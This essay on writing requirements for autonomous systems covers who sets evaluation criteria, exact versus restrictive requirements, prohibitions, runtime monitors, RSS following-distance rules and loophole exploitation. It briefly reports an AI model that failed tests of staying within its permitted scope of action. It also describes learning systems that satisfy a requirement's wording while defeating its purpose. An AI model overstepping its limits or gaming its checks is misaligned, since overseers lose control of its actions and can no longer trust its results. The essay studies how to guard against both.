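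Developers can still hold themselves to criteria they wrote. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope of action it had been given (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had set the criterion, run the tests and judged the result itself, and it still gave up a release it expected to earn money from.

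The company's decision to hold back a model is evidence against the view that companies will always pass their own products, but it is one case, and the company may have had legal or commercial reasons as well. Outsiders cannot see how many other models narrowly passed, or whether a stricter evaluator would have stopped one of them. The decision also does not show that the criterion covers the right dangers.

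The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers accept embedded evaluators from outside organisations who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. This kind of access, which the FAA needed in 2012, could let evaluators learn things that a visitor given only the finished model would miss, such as an awkward result from an early trial.

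The pledges alone do not transfer control of the criterion from the companies to the evaluators. An embedded evaluator who can only check whether a model stays below the company's threshold is like the laboratory with the tape measure. Her independence would also depend on who pays her, whether the company can remove her, and whether she can publish findings it dislikes. Because the commitments are pledges, the companies remain free to settle these points themselves or change their minds.

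A law can require outside checks, as Illinois SB 315 does with audits from 2028. The standard the auditor applies determines what those audits can establish. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. If Illinois auditors check compliance with such a framework, the developer will still set the criterion and the auditor will judge only whether the developer kept to it. That would make broken promises easier to detect, but a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. For the state to set the criterion, the law or a regulator would have to specify which dangers developers must test for and which results are unacceptable.

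OpenAI itself supported annual independent audits in a letter to California's governor on 20 October 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 16 November, the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. A court may therefore have to examine the testing after the fact, with help from experts each side has hired.

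## Exact requirements that leave the system its decisions

An outside evaluator who controls the criteria still has to word them. How exact a requirement is and how much it leaves the drone to decide are separate properties, so a requirement can be exact without being confining. If she asks only that the drone deliver medicine "sensibly", two honest testers can watch the same flight and disagree about whether it passed. Prescribing the route, height and speed would get the testers to agree, but it would also make the drone's decisions for it.

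### Exactness and restrictiveness

A requirement is *exact* if any observer with the same evidence can tell a pass from a fail. It is *restrictive* if few possible behaviours pass.

| | Few behaviours pass | Many behaviours pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The drone shall stay within 1 m of the line on the map, at 12 m/s | The package shall land within 3 m of the agreed spot, within two hours |
| Inexact | The drone shall fly much as our best pilot would | The drone shall deliver sensibly |

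Checkmate in chess is an exact requirement that leaves the players free to decide how to meet it. Any two spectators who know the rules will agree on whether a position is checkmate, but the players can reach checkmate in an enormous number of ways.

A requirement can be exact and leave the system its decisions without being good. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to score traffic situations, includes a measure that is 1 if an accident happened and 0 if not. This measure is about as exact as possible, but it gives the same score to a car that missed a cyclist by a hand's width and a car that left the cyclist the whole lane.

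An exact requirement can also be impractical to check. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of requiring a car to have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. This requirement leaves almost every driving decision to the car but would take too long to check directly. When engineers break it down into requirements they can check sooner, they may take some of those decisions away from the car.

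### What exact wording can take away

In Middleton's formation-keeping example, both properties change at once. His vague version requires the vehicle to "maintain assigned formation position" for 95% of manoeuvres. The exact version requires it to stay 400 to 800 m to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 m ahead or behind, which still leaves it a 24-hectare rectangle in which to choose its position.

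Other lines in the exact version remove much of that choice. While moving, the vehicle must match its neighbour's speed to within 5 m/s and its direction to within 10 degrees. If the neighbour drives at 10 m/s, the vehicle can move sideways at no more than about 2.6 m/s. At that speed, crossing from the inner edge of its rectangle to the outer edge takes at least two and a half minutes, which could be too slow if the vehicle has just detected a mine.

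Two of the lines also conflict. One requires a vehicle that is out of position to move back at more than 10 m/s. The other requires it to match its neighbour's speed to within 5 m/s, so if the neighbour has halted, it can go no faster than 5 m/s. Middleton probably meant the first rule as an exception to the second, but the wording doesn't make it one. No one could have found this conflict in the vague version, because it has no numbers to compare. A program can find such conflicts once the wording is exact, and Middleton recommends standard sentence patterns partly so that software can translate requirements into logic and check them.

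His other example concerns which enemy radars the vehicle should jam first. The vague version requires "adequate" jamming of "priority" threats with minimal power. The exact version lists threats in a table in order of priority and adds that threats already within range of friendly forces come first. Two clerks with the table would put the same threats in the same order, so the vehicle no longer has a decision to make and only applies a fixed rule, as a thermostat does, but with more inputs.

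That may be what the army wants, since a commander can predict what the vehicle will jam. If the army wanted the vehicle to set its own priorities, it could cap the average power transmitted and limit the share of time that enemy radars track friendly vehicles across engagements chosen by the tester. These requirements would be just as exact, but the tester would need a good simulation of the enemy's radars, whereas checking the order against a table takes minutes.

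### Choices that affect the outcome

For the purposes of writing requirements, a system has genuine autonomy to the extent that its requirements leave open choices that affect the outcome.

Both parts of this definition are necessary. A drone that may drain either of two identical batteries first has a choice, but the choice makes no difference to the patient. A drone that must follow a line on a map may meet gusts and washing lines that affect the delivery, but it can't choose how to deal with them. A drone that picks its own approach to a garden has a choice that matters, because a poor approach could lose the medicine.

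The definition does not depend on how intelligent the software is. Leahy and colleagues would call even an intelligent factory robot automated, because the factory controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict all its decisions.

### The robot arm

The Department of Defense's guidebook gives a seemingly simple example in which systems engineers must write a requirement for a robot arm to avoid the objects in its workspace while it grasps a tool. The Department finds that such attempts often fail in one of two ways.

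Engineers may specify the behaviour in such detail that the autonomy designer has nothing left to do. Because they aren't specialists in autonomy, they are also likely to make mistakes. They may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. They may instead forbid contact with the objects on a reference list, but no list can include everything that might turn up on a workbench. If somebody leaves an unlisted coffee cup there, the arm can knock it over and still comply with the requirement.

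In the other, reviewers strike out everything about the arm's decisions as "untestable" or "not specific enough". Only a very general statement remains, perhaps that the arm shall retrieve tools safely. The designer then has to guess what the users need, and a tester has nothing to measure.

A version that avoids both failures might look like this, with invented numbers:

> In a workspace arranged by the tester, the arm shall lift the named tool 30 cm above the bench within 40 seconds. It shall not press on any other object with a force above 5 N, or move any other object by more than 2 cm. It shall do this in at least 95 of 100 workspaces.

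The operating conditions would limit the workspace to, say, 15 objects of up to 2 kg each, in ordinary indoor light. They would also require that a person operating the arm remotely can reach the tool within the same limits, so the tester cannot set an impossible task.

"Any other object" removes the contradiction by exempting the tool, and it covers the coffee cup without a list. The 5 N limit, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, allows the arm to brush against a cable, which a ban on all contact would not. Five newtons could still push a light glass across the bench, so the requirement also sets a limit of 2 cm.

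Everything else is up to the arm. It can reach over or around the clutter, lean gently on the cable, or spend half its time looking before it moves. A rigid arm with excellent cameras and a soft arm that relies on touch could both pass. If the tester measures forces with her own sensors under the objects, arms of other designs don't need to produce a particular kind of internal log.

Lowering the limit from 5 N to 0.5 N would make the requirement more restrictive but no more exact, since a gauge can measure either. The lower limit would probably rule out the soft arm, so whoever sets it should be able to identify an object on the bench that breaks at 1 N.

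The requirement does not yet cover cases where the arm should give up. The tester can add 20 workspaces in which she has walled in the tool, and require the arm to stop and report within 40 seconds that it cannot reach the tool. She mixes these, unlabeled, with the other hundred, so an arm cannot pass both groups by always refusing or always trying.

This takes more work than checking compliance with a list. Someone has to arrange 120 workbenches, fit sensors to the objects and confirm that a person can do the task on a hundred of them. A hundred trials can also demonstrate only a modest success rate, so an arm that handles explosives would need many more.

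### Writing down who decides

The Department of Defense first advises drafters to favor results over methods, the same preference that underlies performance specifications. Its next three points matter particularly for freedom of choice: drafters should list the decisions that belong to the system, require only the minimum capability users need, and record the operating conditions the requirement assumes.

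For the delivery drone, the list of decisions might begin like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Route and approach to the garden | Drone | Stay out of the air ambulance's corridor |
| Whether to land, wait or go home | Drone | Tell the pharmacy within one minute |
| Whether a neighbour may take the package | Pharmacist | Drone holds the package until she answers |
| What to do when a motor fails | Fault-management software | Overrides the drone's other plans |
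| Whether to fly in winds above 12 m/s | Nobody | Outside the operating conditions |

The second row helps the evaluator judge the flight in which the drone saw an inflatable toy and turned back without delivering the medicine. Turning back was the drone's decision, so that flight alone doesn't breach the requirement. If the drone turns back too often, the share of patients who get their medicine within two hours will fall below the required level. The evaluator can count those patients without deciding what a perfect drone would have done about the toy.

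The fourth row follows the Department's advice to define the boundaries between the autonomy, the fault-handling software and any safety monitor. Without such a rule, two programs could send the motors conflicting commands. Uber avoided this problem by switching off Volvo's automatic braking.

Requiring only the minimum allows more designs. If the heaviest medicine package weighs 1.2 kg, requiring drones to carry 2 kg excludes smaller and quieter ones with no benefit to patients. However, a 1.2 kg requirement leaves the service no spare capacity when a doctor prescribes something heavier.

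The car industry uses the term *operational design domain* for the stated conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as the type of road, weather and time of day. Narrow conditions make a requirement easier to write and meet, but a drone that has to work only on calm, dry days will be of little use in a wet or windy season. The system also needs a way to recognise that it has left its domain. Leahy and colleagues add that its internal model of the domain may be wrong, so it could leave the domain without detecting this.

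The Department acknowledges three drawbacks to its advice: it takes more work at the start, some goals are hard to quantify, and it requires people who understand both autonomous behaviour and formal methods. A given project may have few such people, which would help explain how the robot arm's requirements go wrong.

### Prohibited behaviours

Requirements can also leave a system free by forbidding a few things and permitting the rest. Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, recommend this for the US Navy's undersea drones. Operators communicate with a submerged vehicle mainly by sound, over a connection that is slow and often drops out, so they can't step in when the vehicle does something unexpected.

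Fasano and Silva, in a study published by the Naval Postgraduate School, call these prohibitions negative requirements. Examples include bans on entering restricted areas, limits on what the vehicle may do near sensitive infrastructure, and rules for abandoning a mission when sensors deteriorate. Fasano and Silva want each requirement traced to a hazard, a legal limit or an ethical concern. Testers would try to provoke the forbidden behaviour with difficult scenarios and injected faults, and would repeat the tests whenever engineers retrain the software. The vehicle's search tactics can then keep changing while the prohibitions stay the same.

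Prohibitions also have to be exact, such as "within 200 m of any cable on the chart" rather than "unsafe proximity to undersea infrastructure." The 200 m rule has the same weakness as the robot arm's list, because the chart may omit a cable. Poor sensors also make the rule more restrictive than it looks. If the vehicle's position estimate could be wrong by 300 m, the vehicle has to stay 500 m from the charted cable to be sure of keeping 200 m away.

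Fasano and Silva define prohibitions as holding under any conditions, which is risky when there are several. Suppose one rule makes the vehicle surface if its navigation fails, and another forbids it to surface in a shipping lane. If its navigation fails beneath a shipping lane, the vehicle has to break one of the rules. The engineers can avoid this only by ranking the rules or describing the exceptions, which requires them to anticipate the combination.

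Prohibitions are also not enough on their own, because a vehicle that never leaves the pier complies with all of them. They need to be paired with a positive requirement, such as surveying a certain share of the seabed in a given time. There is little evidence that the whole approach works. Fasano and Silva applied it only on paper, to an imaginary programme, and say that it still needs empirical validation.

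### Monitors that can overrule the system

A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that watches a system while it operates and steps in when the system is about to break a rule. Fasano and Silva propose putting their prohibitions into a runtime monitor they call a sidecar. The mission software chooses what to do, and the sidecar blocks any action that crosses a limit. They suggest giving the sidecar to a different contractor, so that the people rewarded for mission performance don't also enforce the limits.

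A monitor lets engineers use a component they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network, because the simpler monitor catches some of the component's mistakes. The Department of Defense notes that testers can also explore more aggressively with a monitor in place. But it warns that monitors make a system more complex, use computing power and need their own verification. The hardest part is defining the boundary between safe and unsafe, which may depend on many quantities at once, and checking it in real time.

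Recognising a problem is also easier than deciding what to do about it. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a car's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should. The car could then brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. The monitor alone cannot choose between these options, and stopping could be the worst choice in a tunnel. Somebody also has to write and verify requirements for the fallback.

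The monitor's settings determine how much autonomy the drone has left. If the monitor intervenes whenever the drone comes within 50 m of a house, it is effectively flying the drone in any village. Testers should therefore record every intervention. Two drones that each complete 100 safe landings get the same score, but one that needed two interventions has shown much more judgement of its own than one that needed sixty.

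### People as the standard

When nobody can say in advance what a good decision is, the evaluator can test whether the system does as well as a trained person. The Department of Defense suggests taking thresholds from existing proficiency standards. The system can then choose its own method, and the threshold comes from outside the design team. But a suitable human standard may not exist, some standards need an expert to interpret them, and a standard written for people may not fit a machine with very different abilities.

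Standards for people also have gaps. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) examined how the US Navy approves aircraft and pilots. Engineers approve an aircraft assuming that a qualified pilot will fly it. A commanding officer approves the pilot, based largely on trust in the decisions the pilot will make when something unusual happens.

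Costello broke down how helicopter pilots choose a landing place and land in it, and turned the steps into a formal specification. One rule makes a landing zone invalid if the wind or elevation is outside its limits. He also analysed flight tests of an autonomous landing system. It could do the task in controlled conditions, but it failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement.

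This is one system from several years ago, and newer ones may cope better. A pilot's checklist is only part of the human standard, so an evaluator who bases her requirements on it alone leaves out the judgement that the commanding officer was trusting. To include that judgement, she could put pilots and the autonomous system through the same unfamiliar landings and compare the results, though this would take many more flight hours.

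### An exact rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that combines several of these techniques. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it while working at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. Its best-known rule gives the shortest safe distance behind another car:

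*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Minimum distance between the cars | To be calculated |
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Hardest the rear car might accelerate during its response time | 3 m/s² |
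| *b* | Least the rear car will brake after that | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Hardest the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the same formula but describes *a* as the front car's acceleration. That must be a slip, because the formula adds *aρ* to the rear car's speed.

The formula describes what happens when the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. In the half second before it responds, the rear car travels 10 m plus 0.4 m, the first two terms, and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 m to stop, which is the third term. The front car stops in 25 m, the last term. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

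With any shorter gap, this worst case would end in a collision, so for the chosen values the rule is no stricter than necessary. Beyond the minimum distance, the car can choose its speed, its lane and whether to overtake. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes an RSS rule as a condition and a "proper response". Here the condition is keeping the minimum distance, and the response is to brake when the car is about to violate it. A runtime monitor could enforce the rule even if the planner was built without it.

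*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to prove that the rule prevents collisions along the lane. Its model leaves the car's control choices open, so the proof covers every choice that the rules allow. This makes the rule a clear example of an exact requirement that leaves real decisions to the system. But the proof is about a model, and it depends on the values that somebody puts into the formula.

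### Whoever chooses the values sets the strictness

Changing one value at a time has a large effect:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| Response time is 1 s | 63 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² or less | 35 m |

The same car, following at 30 m, fails with the first set of values and passes with the second. If every car kept exactly the minimum distance, a lane could carry about 1,500 cars an hour at 43 m and 2,500 at 24 m. A developer would therefore have commercial reasons to prefer the shorter distance, and a transport ministry might prefer it too.

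The shorter distance is safe only if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², it can follow the rule exactly and still, in the worst case, hit the stopped car in front at about 45 km/h.

RSS is also a case of developers writing criteria for their own kind of product. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed to define the minimum that every self-driving car must satisfy, and in the same paper described a system design that satisfies it. The distance rule does pass the rival-design test, because it refers only to speeds, distances and braking, so a tester can apply it to a car with any sensors or software. The greater risk is in the values chosen for the rule's parameters.

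An evaluator can measure the rear car's response time and braking on a wet track. She has to assume a value for the front car's braking, and choosing it means deciding how rare an emergency stop the public wants protection from. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a related point about RSS as a whole. RSS forbids aggressive driving and permits assertive driving, and the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts.

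IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, partly separates these questions. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. An engineer from Intel, Mobileye's parent company, chaired the group that wrote it, but the standard does not require anyone to use RSS. It also does not set values for these assumptions, so a developer can follow it and still choose how strict to be unless a regulator intervenes.

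The most detailed criticism of RSS is about how much conditions vary. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) uses the term "permissiveness" for how free a system is to operate within its safety constraints. It compares an icy hill with a flat, dry road. If the rear car can brake at only 1 m/s² on ice while the front car has found dry tarmac, the RSS formula requires a following distance of more than 215 m. A car that always kept that distance would be safer, but few people would want to ride in it. A car that adjusts the distance needs an estimate of how slippery the road is, both under its own wheels and under the car in front, and that estimate may be wrong. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* likewise lists road surface, slope and uncertain perception among the difficulties.

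A further weakness is that the safety proof also requires other road users to follow certain rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) considers it unrealistic to expect every driver to do so all the time. RSS is meant to ensure that a car does not cause a crash, which is weaker than ensuring that it will not be in one. That may be enough to settle an insurance claim, but it meets only part of the need of a passenger who wants to get home unhurt.

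### Meeting the wording and defeating the purpose

One objection to open requirements is that the more behaviours they allow, the more their writers will fail to foresee, and some of these will meet the wording but defeat the purpose. For example, the robot arm could lift the tool by its handle with the blade pointing at the technician. It could also push a glass 1.9 cm towards the edge of the bench on every run, within the 2 cm limit each time, until the glass falls off.

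Prescribing the arm's movements would not reliably fix the problem. The over-detailed version of the requirement listed forbidden objects but left out coffee cups. A prescribed movement can also become harmful when the bench changes, because the arm is not allowed to do anything else.

The objection is stronger for systems that learn by trial and error. A human engineer who reads "lift the tool" will not normally design an arm that endangers the technician, because she knows what tools are for. A learning program that tries millions of movements and keeps whatever scores well lacks that knowledge unless its training supplies it. An open requirement lets the program try a wider range of movements, and it may settle on the blade grip simply because that grip is quick.

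The evaluator can close both of the arm's loopholes with prohibitions and varied scenarios. She can forbid the arm from pointing a blade at anyone within reach. She can also run ten tasks in a row without tidying the bench, which would show the glass moving gradually towards the edge. Both changes keep the requirement exact without specifying how the arm should move.

This reply has limits, because a prohibition covers only a trick that somebody has seen or imagined, and varied scenarios reveal a trick only if one of them lets it do visible harm. Prohibitions also accumulate. After thirty, the arm may have hardly any permitted movements left, and the evaluator will in effect have designed how it moves. Each prohibition therefore needs a record of the hazard it addresses, so that a later team can remove the prohibition once the hazard is gone.

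To look for the remaining tricks, the evaluator can have people who use the tools watch a random sample of passing runs and say whether they would accept them. Their judgement is less exact than a force gauge, so she should report it separately without changing the measured result. If they object to a run, they have found either another trick to prohibit or a fault in the original wording. If they watch 50 runs and object to none, she can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of passing runs are unacceptable.
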